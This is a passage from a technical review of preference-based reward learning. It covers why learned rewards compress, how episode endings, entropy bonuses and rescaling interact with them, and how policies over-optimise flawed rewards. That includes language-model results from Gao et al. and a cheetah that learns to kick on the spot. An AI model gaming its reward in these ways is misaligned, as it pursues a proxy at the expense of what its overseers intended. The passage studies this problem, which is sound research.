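Choi's group also tried a different formula for the preference probability. Bradley–Terry raises $e$ to the power of each segment's total reward before comparing the segments, whereas the group's formula compares the totals directly, as $R_A/(R_A+R_B)$. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 under Bradley–Terry give the same probabilities as totals of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 under the ratio. The gaps are equal under Bradley–Terry, but under the ratio the gap between the best two segments is almost three times the gap between the worst two. The plots also showed wider gaps among the best segments with the ratio. Some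 of the flatness at the top of a Bradley–Terry reward therefore comes from the formula, and the same labels could support a more spread-out reward.

### Small differences add up over a segment

Predicting a preference with 95% confidence requires a margin of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Over a 50-step segment, that is an average difference of only 0.059 per step, or 3% of the range from −1 to 1. By then the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the margin has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows further, so summing the rewards doesn't prevent them from spreading out, but training can come close to a good fit before they do.

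How far they spread also depends on how the comparisons link up. If each clip appears in only one pair, a flexible network can give every winner about 0.03 and every loser about −0.03. In a ranking, the gaps have to add up. The ranked lists that Choi and colleagues built contained about nine groups of equally good segments on average. Eight gaps of 2.94 make 23.6, which over 25 steps is 0.94 per step, or 47% of the range. An isolated pair of 25-step segments needs only 6%. (A shared feature such as speed also links separate pairs, because a reward that rises with speed has to place a slow winner below a fast loser.)

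Because the model compares summed rewards, a penalty on large rewards also favours spreading credit over many steps. Suppose a robot arm wins a comparison because of a good grasp that takes 10 of the 50 steps. The network could reach a margin of 2.94 by adding 0.294 to each of those 10 steps or 0.059 to all 50. The squares of these additions sum to 0.86 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the second solution, which barely distinguishes the grasp from the approach.

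Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *DPR* that learning from labels on whole clips brings in information unrelated to any single step and makes the per-step reward unstable. They instead use a diffusion model to judge single steps, treating every step of a preferred clip as good and every step of a rejected clip as bad. This also pulls scores towards the middle, because a perfectly fitted classifier of this kind would give 0.5 to any step that is equally common in preferred and rejected clips, even if the step is excellent.

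### Penalties keep gaps small

Most training methods include something that discourages large rewards, such as a penalty on the weights or an early stop. The effect is easiest to calculate for two behaviours that each have a single total reward. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, we assume each reward comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a unit Gaussian prior). If one behaviour wins all $n$ of its comparisons with the other, the most probable gap $\Delta$ maximises

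$$n \log \sigma(\Delta) - \frac{\Delta^2}{4}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

The best gap would be infinite for any $n$ without the prior. With the prior, one win gives a gap of about 0.67 (a predicted probability of 66%), ten wins about 2.13 (89%), and a hundred wins about 3.91 (98%). One win matters most here, since most robot segments appear in only one comparison. A gap of 0.67 spread over 50 steps is 0.013 per step, less than 1% of the range.

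This figure depends on where the prior applies. If each *step* has its own unit Gaussian prior, the total over 50 steps can vary much more, and one win gives a margin of about 3.4, though the difference per step is still only 0.067. A penalty on a network's weights is not exactly equivalent to either prior, but it has the same general effect.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, get a similar answer from a different prior. For their language reward model, they treat the preference probability as uncertain, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely at first. They prove that their loss has a single best solution with a finite gap. At their standard prior strength, one win gives a probability of ⅔, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69. They weaken the prior as the model receives more example comparisons, and with 16 examples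 the best probability rises to 17/18 and the gap to 2.8.

Shrinkage of this kind is often sensible, because one win is weak evidence. Label smoothing, a remedy for overfitting, produces it on purpose.

### Ties and conflicting labels

If labellers prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons and B to A in the other 40%, the best-fitting reward gap between them is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, or 0.008 per step. For a pair that always ties, the gap is zero.

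A small gap between two clips' rewards may be correct. Two equally fast cheetahs should tie, and a labeller who is split 60/40 may be looking at two nearly equal clips. A small gap is a problem when labels hide real differences. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, note that a person who sees two poor behaviours can call them equal but cannot report that both are bad. The tie keeps the two rewards close without lowering either. Early in training, when most clips are poor, many labels may be of this kind.

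Random mistakes compress large reward differences more than small ones. If a labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula and 10% of the answers are then flipped at random, a true reward gap of 0.5 becomes a fitted gap of 0.40 (79% of its true size), while a gap of 5 becomes 2.14 (43%). The fitted gap for that pair cannot exceed $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, however large the true gap is.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this kind of shrinkage in language models. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses, with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random, and tested them on 8,552 clean pairs. The average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for a model with 2 billion. In theory, swapping a fraction $s$ of labels multiplies every preference probability's distance from ½ by $1-2s$,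 so small margins should halve at 25% and large ones sooner. The larger model's margins shrank less than this predicts.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so accuracy was a poor early sign of collapse. When 50% were swapped, the labels contained no information. The share of confident correct predictions fell from 39% to almost zero, while confident wrong predictions did not become more common. Longer responses still tended to get higher scores, though the differences were tiny. A collapsed reward for a cheetah could likewise rank behaviour by an irrelevant feature such as leg swing.

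It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu ran two further tests with 30% of the labels reversed, one reversing the closest pairs and the other the clearest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. People are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, although they would rarely get every one wrong.

These models trained on each comparison only once, so they had little chance to memorise individual wrong labels. A robot's reward model trains on the same few hundred labels many times and may fit each wrong label separately. In that case, wrong labels would cause overfitting instead of shrinkage.

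### Behaviour that nobody compared

A reward network's outputs usually start close to zero, the middle of the tanh range, and only training on labelled clips moves them. For the linear reward $\hat\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, each training step changes the weights by a combination of the labelled feature differences $x_i$. If the weights start at zero, a behaviour whose features are orthogonal to all of these differences keeps a reward of exactly zero throughout training.

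A neural network is less predictable because its features change during training. Behaviour that has more of a rewarded feature than any labelled clip may get an extreme value instead of a central one. For example, if faster cheetahs always won, a cheetah faster than any in the labelled clips may get a reward close to 1. The pull towards zero applies to behaviour unrelated to those clips, so a reward of zero might mean that the behaviour is mediocre or that no label has ever affected it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

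A small maze experiment gives some indirect evidence. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained a reward network on 100 human choices between 20-step paths and plotted its values as a heat map. The model ordered 79.8% of test pairs correctly, but they found that it had overfitted and that its reward was poorly distributed over the maze. It gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, and the policy trained on it simply moved down. When they used the similarity between paths to extend the 100 choices to 4,115 pairs, accuracy rose to 84.7% and the heat map looked more sensible. They didn't measure the spread of the rewards, so the result shows uneven coverage but not necessarily bunching around a central value.

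### Averaging models that disagree

The three reward networks in an ensemble may give very different values to behaviour that the labels don't cover. Suppose they score an unfamiliar gait at 0.8, −0.7 and 0.2. The controller receives the average, 0.1, although two of the three scores are far from zero. For a familiar gait with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average stays high, at 0.8.

If all $K$ members have the same spread and every two of them have correlation $\rho$, the spread of their average is smaller by a factor of

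$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

If three ensemble members have equal variance, the standard deviation of their average is 0.58 times that of a single member when they are uncorrelated, 0.82 times when their pairwise correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, and the same when they agree completely. A histogram of each member's rewards would therefore show whether averaging caused the bunching. Published control studies usually describe the ensemble without reporting how much it shrinks the spread of rewards, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

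### How margins can grow while rewards bunch

Margins can be large even when rewards fall in a narrow range. A margin is the sum of 50 per-step reward differences, so small differences can add up to a large margin. Margins and rewards are also measured on different behaviour, and training widens margins only for labelled pairs and for behaviour that resembles them.

Suppose 1% of all steps are in labelled clips, and the learned rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 on those steps and 0.05 on the rest. Over all steps, the standard deviation is 0.07. A histogram of the labelled steps would fill most of the range, while a histogram of the whole training run would show a narrow peak at zero with thin tails. Studies that measure different steps could therefore disagree about whether the same network's rewards bunch in the middle.

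One result from control suggests that the collapse isn't general. Bai and colleagues ran a trained policy on the cheetah and on a window-opening task, and plotted the learned and true rewards over time. Without their limit on the margin, the learned reward had a higher variance and was further from the true reward. They normalised the learned reward before plotting it, so its original scale isn't visible, but it wasn't flat on the behaviour relevant to that policy. Plain Bradley–Terry training can evidently produce a reward that varies too much in one region, even if it varies too little elsewhere.

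### What more labels would fix

More labels can move the predicted reward for neglected behaviour away from zero, but only if they include that behaviour or something like it. Another thousand comparisons of running cheetahs would barely change the predicted reward for a cheetah on its back. The same labels would reduce the shrinkage from averaging an ensemble, because its members' predictions differ less once the data determine the reward.

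Whether more comparisons weaken the effect of regularisation depends on whether the training code sums or averages the loss. If it sums the loss over comparisons, more wins outweigh a fixed penalty, and the gap grows from 0.67 to 2.13 to 3.91 as above. Many programs average the loss, and with a fixed penalty, a behaviour that wins every comparison then gets a gap of 0.67 whether it has won once or a thousand times. Developers then have to weaken the penalty by hand or tune it on held-out data, as Christiano's group did.

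Because the model sums rewards over each clip, a difference of 0.059 per step is enough for 95% confidence in a preference, however many labels it is trained on. More labels do link more clips together, which forces their rewards apart. Ranked lists create these links with fewer labels.

Whether more labels correct the compressed reward gaps depends on the type of label noise. The convergence result of Sun and colleagues covers labellers whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but convergence may take many labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise of this kind changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results still followed the scaling trend that the theory predicted, though slightly less closely than with clean labels, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more samples. If a labeller instead gets a fixed 10% of answers wrong, more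 labels would only make the estimates of the compressed gaps more precise, and the estimate for a true gap of 5 would settle at 2.14.

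## When does a reward squeezed into a narrow range harm the policy?

In principle, a narrow range is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy doesn't change. Model A in the earlier table squeezed the cheetah's returns to a tenth of their true spread, but a perfect optimiser would still find the policy that runs at 4 metres per second. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if every episode lasts 1,000 steps, because every return then shifts by the same amount.

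The argument fails if episodes can end early, if the optimiser maximises something besides reward, or if the squeezing is uneven. It also covers only which policy is best, not how easily training finds it.

### Episodes that can end early

Many simulated robots end their episode by falling over, and the simulator counts everything afterwards as zero reward. The sign of the reward then decides whether staying upright is worthwhile. With a discount of 0.99, a constant reward of $r$ per step is worth

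$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} 0.99^i\, r = \frac{r}{1-0.99} = 100\,r$$

A hopping robot that gets a reward of −0.05 per step can stay up forever for a discounted return of −5 or fall at once for a return of about 0, so the best policy is to fall. At +0.05 per step, staying up forever gives a return of 5, so the best policy is to stay up. The two reward functions differ by a constant 0.10 per step, so they fit comparisons between equal-length segments equally well.

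The shift causes the harm here, since multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes its sign. But when rewards span a narrow range, even a small shift can change the sign. A shift of −0.10 would reduce a hopping reward of 0.50 per step to 0.40, and the robot would still stay up. The same shift would reduce a reward of 0.05 to −0.05, making falling the better choice.

A collapsed reward can also stop a controller from improving partway through training. Without rescaling, model A gives a reward per step of −0.03 at 1 metre per second, −0.01 at 2, 0.01 at 3 and 0.03 at 4. The cheetah's episodes never end early, but a hopper's episode ends when it falls, so with these rewards it would score higher by falling than by moving at 2 metres per second. A policy that learns to fall early in training may never reach 3 metres per second, where the reward is positive.

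*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that the harm can be severe with human labels. In its grid world, a delivery van loses reward on almost every move and gains 50 at its destination. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to 1,437 human comparisons of three-step segments produced a policy that scored −12.7, where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that in this kind of task, a policy trained on a poor reward can avoid every terminal state forever and keep losing reward.

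The labels themselves were informative. A different preference model, which assumes that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible play, scored 0.999 on the same data. A constant shift changes that model's predictions, so the labels can be used to rule out such a shift.

In each of the 1,437 pairs, both segments had the same number of moves before any ending, so the Bradley–Terry model couldn't learn whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers then collected pairs in which one segment ended sooner, as well as pairs of finished and unfinished segments, and fixed the reward after an ending at zero. When they split the enlarged dataset into ten parts of about 181 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model trained on each part led to a near-optimal policy. The remedy assumes that people value the time after an ending at exactly zero, which may be false if finishing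 early frees the robot for other work.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that some bias remains even with this remedy. They ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, with 10 to 1,000 scripted comparisons each, and gave every learned function to two controllers. The first maximised the function's sum over time. The second took the action with the highest immediate value, which a constant shift cannot affect. The two performed differently in only 75 tests (7%). In 73 of these, the better controller was the one the researchers predicted from the total reward of the most rewarding loop, a path that returns to its starting state. If that total is positive, the first controller circles forever, and if it is negative, the controller heads for an ending. The scripted labels followed the alternative preference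 model, so the 7% rate may not carry over to Bradley–Terry labels and is even less likely to carry over to robots.

Robotics researchers met the same problem in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a classifier trained to tell the robot's behaviour from an expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed a common version whose rewards are always positive. In its example, an expert reaches a goal in two steps, and a rival policy goes back and repeats the first step before finishing. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's route earns more only if the first step's reward is below about 2% of the second's, but with a fully trained classifier it would be 63%.

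Always-negative rewards bias the agent toward ending the episode, which can look like success. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. Their agents still learned to complete the simpler grid-world tasks, because reaching the goal stopped the penalties. In worlds where opening the wrong door or stepping into lava also ended the episode, always-negative rewards led to poor policies even with a trained classifier.

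A high score on a task where episodes can end early is therefore weak evidence that the reward is good. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a check with two tiny tasks that are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

Some researchers choose the reward's sign themselves. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forces all rewards to be negative in an aircraft-style landing task, where an episode's end usually means success, and positive in two tasks of fixed length. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, partly because the ending can reveal what the task is. Both solutions rely on the designer's knowledge of the task, because the comparison labels don't determine the sign.

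### Entropy bonuses

The bonus for randomness in soft actor-critic is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its actions are, multiplied by a *temperature* $\alpha$. If the critic's values for two actions in the same state differ by $g$, the ideal policy favours the better action by

$$e^{\,g/\alpha} \text{ to } 1$$

At a temperature of 0.2, a gap of 1 between two actions gives odds of 148 to 1 in favour of the better one. A gap of 0.059, the per-step difference that produces a 95% confident preference, gives odds of only 1.34 to 1, so the policy takes the worse action 43% of the time.

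These odds assume that the two actions' rewards differ for only one step. If the difference of 0.059 lasts for 50 steps, the discounted gap is 2.3 and the odds exceed 100,000 to 1. A narrow range therefore matters most for actions with brief effects, such as a small correction to one joint.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, varied the scale of hand-written rewards on a four-legged robot. Small rewards made the policy nearly uniform, and it performed much worse. When rewards were large, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. The best multiplier was 5 for four of the six benchmark robots, including a cheetah, and 10 or 20 for two versions of a humanoid. Multiplying rewards by 5 is equivalent to setting the temperature to 0.2.

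Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) found in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reward multipliers from about 1 to 10 worked well on standard benchmarks, but a simulated version of a real four-legged robot needed values about a hundred times larger. This suggests that a tenfold collapse in the reward's range could harm the policy at a fixed temperature, because it would turn a multiplier of 5 into an effective 0.5, below the range that worked on the benchmarks.

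They solved this by adjusting the temperature $\alpha$ during training. The designer sets a target entropy, usually −1 per action dimension, which gives −6 for the cheetah. (The entropy of a continuous distribution is negative when it is concentrated enough.) The algorithm lowers $\alpha$ when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. If every reward shrinks by the same factor, $\alpha$ can shrink with it. In the example above, $\alpha$ would fall from 0.2 to 0.0118, and the odds for a gap of 0.059 would return to 148 to 1. With this method, the same settings worked on the benchmarks and on the four-legged robot.

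The reward's scale can still matter when the temperature is tuned automatically. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater vehicle with automatic tuning but doesn't let the temperature fall below 0.018. At that floor, a gap of 0.059 between two actions gives odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the better one. In preference learning, the reward's scale can also jump whenever new labels arrive, and the temperature then takes time to adjust.

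The bonus also affects whether a walker stays upright. At an entropy of −6 and a temperature of 0.0118, it contributes −0.07 per step. A six-jointed walker that earns 0.05 per step for staying up is then better off falling.

### Uneven squeezing

A single temperature can't correct a reward that is steep in some places and flat in others. The flat part is often at the top of the reward range, where a trained policy has to choose between good behaviours.

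Suppose one cheetah gait runs at 4 metres per second for 80% of its steps and stumbles at 1 metre per second for the rest. Its true reward averages 0.34 per step, against 0.30 for a steady run at 3 metres per second. Suppose also that the learned reward is −0.50 at 1 metre per second, 0.50 at 3 and 0.55 at 4. This reward orders the three speeds correctly and uses half of its range, but the average learned reward is 0.34 for the faster gait and 0.50 for the steady run. Training would therefore favour the slower gait, even if every learned reward were multiplied by ten.

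Random outcomes cause the same problem. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability, so the risky action is better on average. If the learned reward lowers the 11 to 9, the outcomes keep their order but the safe action becomes better on average. Kaufmann and colleagues give the same reason for learning how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

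An experiment in the 2022 paper used grid worlds with a safe exit that gave a reward of 50 and risky exits that gave one of two rewards at random. Trained on 3,000 error-free comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model led to near-optimal policies in none of the ten worlds where the risky rewards were 1,000 or −50, and in none of the ten where they were 100 or −1,000. Labels with Bradley–Terry noise contain some information about the size of a gap. With these labels, the policies were near-optimal in all ten worlds with risky rewards of 100 or −1,000, but still in none of those with 1,000 or −50.

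Some loss functions, by design, push all good behaviour towards the same predicted return. Kharyal and colleagues analyse an earlier method in which people rate clips as, say, bad, neutral or good. Its loss pulls the predicted return of every clip in a class towards the middle of that class. With three equal classes between 0 and 1, every good clip is pulled towards 0.83, whether it is barely good or excellent. They prove that the true reward does not, in general, minimise this loss. A policy that already earns the top rating would get little guidance on how to improve.

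### Rescaling restores the errors too

Dividing the learned rewards by their standard deviation widens a narrow range by keeping the variance at 1, but it does not make the rewards more accurate. Suppose the learned rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, made up of a part that follows the true reward (standard deviation 0.04) and an independent error (standard deviation 0.03). Division raises these to 0.8 and 0.6, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

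Widening the reward range can harm the policy if the temperature stays fixed. Suppose the reward model overrates a strange kicking motion by 0.15. At a temperature of 0.2, this error multiplies the odds of the kick by 2.1. Rescaling the rewards to a wider range raises the error to 3, which multiplies the odds by about 3 million. The narrow range had kept the policy too random to exploit the mistake fully. Some planners fail even with standardised rewards.

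Dividing without first subtracting the mean also enlarges any offset. *ProRL* (2026) shows the consequence in a recommendation system that builds a path of suggested items. When rewards had unit variance but kept their positive average, the policy quickly learned to make every path as long as possible, at about ten items. *ProRL* also tested subtracting fixed offsets between 0 and 1, but only a very narrow band worked. Robots whose episodes can end early face the same risk.

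Christiano's group also subtracted the mean, and normalised each reward model in the ensemble before averaging them. This undoes the shrinkage within each model, but it also gives a model that has learned almost nothing the same spread as one that has learned a lot. Updating the standard deviation as the policy improves can also magnify errors in the learned reward. Once a simulated cheetah settles at one speed, its rewards vary less and most of the remaining variation may be error, which grows when the rewards are divided by the smaller standard deviation.

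### Rescale and retrain

With a scripted teacher, a researcher can test whether the narrow range or the reward's errors are to blame. The test freezes the learned reward, trains four controllers from scratch with identical settings and several random seeds each, and compares their true returns. For a reward squeezed to a tenth of its proper spread, the runs are:

| Run | Reward used in training |
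| --- | --- |
| 1 | Learned reward |
| 2 | Learned reward × 10 |
| 3 | True reward ÷ 10 |
| 4 | True reward |

If run 1 does badly but run 2 does about as well as run 4, the narrow range caused the harm. Run 3 should also do badly, because it has the same narrow range, even though it has no errors. Model A would probably give this pattern at a fixed temperature. If run 2 does badly while run 3 does well, the learned reward has a fault that scaling can't fix, such as model B's wrong order or a flattened top.

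A poor result in run 2 could also mean that the optimiser failed to find a good policy. To check this, the researcher can score the policies from runs 2 and 4 with the learned reward. If the run 2 policy gets the higher learned return, the reward ranks the worse policy first. If the run 4 policy scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the optimiser in run 2 failed to find the better one.

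Multiplying the learned reward by a positive constant doesn't change its sign, so in tasks that can end early, the test also needs runs that add a small constant to the reward, such as 0.05 or −0.05. If the true return changes sharply between these runs, the policy depends on an offset that comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine. No control study seems to have published the full set of runs for a reward learned from preferences.

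## What happens to true performance as a policy is trained harder on the learned reward?

True return usually rises at first, because even a poor reward model tends to score a simulated cheetah that is running above one that has fallen over. With further training, true return may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on what the policy has to give up to increase the learned reward.

Suppose the cheetah's leg swing $w$, measured in a suitable unit, equals its speed $v$ in every labelled clip. The true reward is $v$ and the learned reward is $v + w$, so the learned reward orders every pair of clips correctly. Suppose also that the motors limit the cheetah to $v + w/2 \le 4$, because wide swings use power that could go into running.

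| Stage of training | Speed $v$ | Swing $w$ | Learned reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motors reach their limit | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Later | 1.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| End | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The policy can increase speed and swing together until the motors reach their limit. After that, each extra unit of swing reduces speed by half a unit but still raises the learned reward by half a unit, so the policy ends up kicking on the spot. The optimiser is working correctly, since a cheetah running at top speed without any swing would earn a learned reward of only 4.

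Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain how training on a learned reward can lower true return. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, moving towards higher learned return also raises true return, provided the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and true return can then fall as learned return rises.

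The tests used small grid worlds, trees and random environments, with 30,400 data points in all. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a fall was common but far from inevitable. The imperfect rewards were blends of two random reward functions, so this rate is weak evidence about rewards fitted to comparisons.

### Errors attract the policy

A neural network reward model makes errors of many sizes across all possible behaviour. Training shifts the policy towards behaviour that the model overrates and away from behaviour that it underrates.

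Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, where the learned reward equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ and both follow bell curves. Each unit of learned reward gained by selection then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

units of true reward. With standard deviations of 0.04 for the true part and 0.03 for the error, this is 0.64. The policy improves by less than its learned return suggests, but it never gets worse. A fall therefore needs something more than independent noise of this kind.

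Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads the policy to produce outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers people compared, and then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Similarly, no clip showed the cheetah with a leg swing of 8 and a speed of 0, so no label counted against that combination.

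New labels collected during training can correct such an error, but only while the labelling budget lasts. On PEBBLE's schedule for the cheetah, the labels run out after about 200,000 steps, and any further training uses a fixed reward.

### How the critic adds up the errors

A critic estimates return over many steps, so small errors in the reward can become large errors in value. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average error in the critic's estimates of true value by

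$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the learned reward and $\alpha$ is the critic's error in estimating the learned return. With a discount of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.05 per step can produce a value error of 5. Both errors are averaged over the states and actions that the *current* policy visits, so the same reward model could have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 for a running policy and 0.5 for a kicking one.

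Choosing the highest estimate makes matters worse. Suppose the policy has ten equally good actions at every step, and the learned reward for each has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. A policy that picks at random collects no error on average. One that always picks the highest learned reward collects 0.077 per step, because the largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Over a long episode with a discount of 0.99, that adds 7.7 to the learned return and nothing to the true return. (The effect is smaller for a network, whose errors on similar actions are correlated.)

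The critic's estimates are noisy too, and the same selection acts on that noise even when the reward is perfect. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) writes the resulting bias in the critic's training target as

$$Z = \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \epsilon_{s',a'}\big) - \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $Q$ is the correct value of each action in the next state and $\epsilon$ is the noise. If all actions are equally good, $Z$ is positive on average although the noise averages zero. Replacing the maximum with an average over the policy's actions nearly removes the bias. Soft actor-critic doesn't compute an exact maximum, but its actor shifts towards actions with high estimates, which has a similar effect.

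*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) measured clear overestimation by the critic in simulated locomotion over a million training steps. The bias from one update may be tiny, but it can build up because the critic learns from its own estimates. On real robots, *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared a standard critic's estimates with the returns the robot later received. During poor stretches of otherwise successful episodes, the critic overestimated by 0.02 to 0.11 on average across five tasks. That system used a reward given at the end of the task, not a reward model fitted to comparisons, so overestimation can arise from the critic alone.

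A common remedy for overestimated values is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, as most versions of soft actor-critic do. This helps with noise in the critics, but both learn from the same reward, so it can't remove an error they share. *OPRIDE* (2026) treats overestimated values as the link between an over-optimised reward and a poor policy, and argues that sparse binary labels make the problem worse.

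Three measurements can separate errors in the critic from errors in the learned reward: the critic's estimate of the learned return, the learned return the policy actually earns, and its true return. If the estimate exceeds the learned return, the critic is wrong. If the policy earns a high learned return but a low true return, the reward is wrong. Most of the evidence from control is of reward errors. The value function can make the damage worse, but over-optimisation doesn't depend on it. *Goodhart in the Planner* found that planners exploit learned rewards too.

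### The curve in language models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

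They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, which is zero when the two are identical. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

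$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero when $d$ has doubled, which means four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and comes down more slowly.

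Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the fall, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data instead of one made no difference to the gold score. The threshold doesn't apply to control, where small networks with a couple of dozen inputs have learned useful rewards from a few hundred labels.

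Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one for the height of the peak. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, and its learned reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion and trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, the researchers tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score along the curve. With $M$ comparisons, this peak followed

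$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. Growth proportional to $M$ explained only 57.1%, $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, but for the larger models $\sqrt{\log M}$ had a clearer advantage. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 15%.

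The theory behind the formula treats optimisation as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve. The expected maximum of $m$ draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the labels can't identify anything better than the best of those. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence restricts selection in a similar way, to roughly the best of $e^K$ draws. Together these give

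$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the bound.

The 2022 formula describes how the gold score changes as optimisation continues against one reward model, including the fall. The 2026 formula covers only the peak of that curve, and finding that peak requires access to the gold score. Its bound levels off instead of falling because it assumes the best possible use of the labels.

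Neither formula applies directly to robots. The language models started out competent, so distance from the starting policy was a sensible measure of optimisation. A robot's policy usually starts out random and has to change a lot before it does anything useful. The 2026 theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas comparing two cheetah gaits affects the learned reward for many similar gaits.

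### High accuracy and low returns in robot tasks

The strongest evidence from continuous control comes from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). Their main experiments used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used a scripted teacher to compare them by true return. They trained the reward network on 52,326 comparisons, then froze it and trained policies on it for a million steps.

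Where a cell below has two numbers, the first is for policies trained on the learned reward and the second is for policies trained on the true reward. All numbers are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
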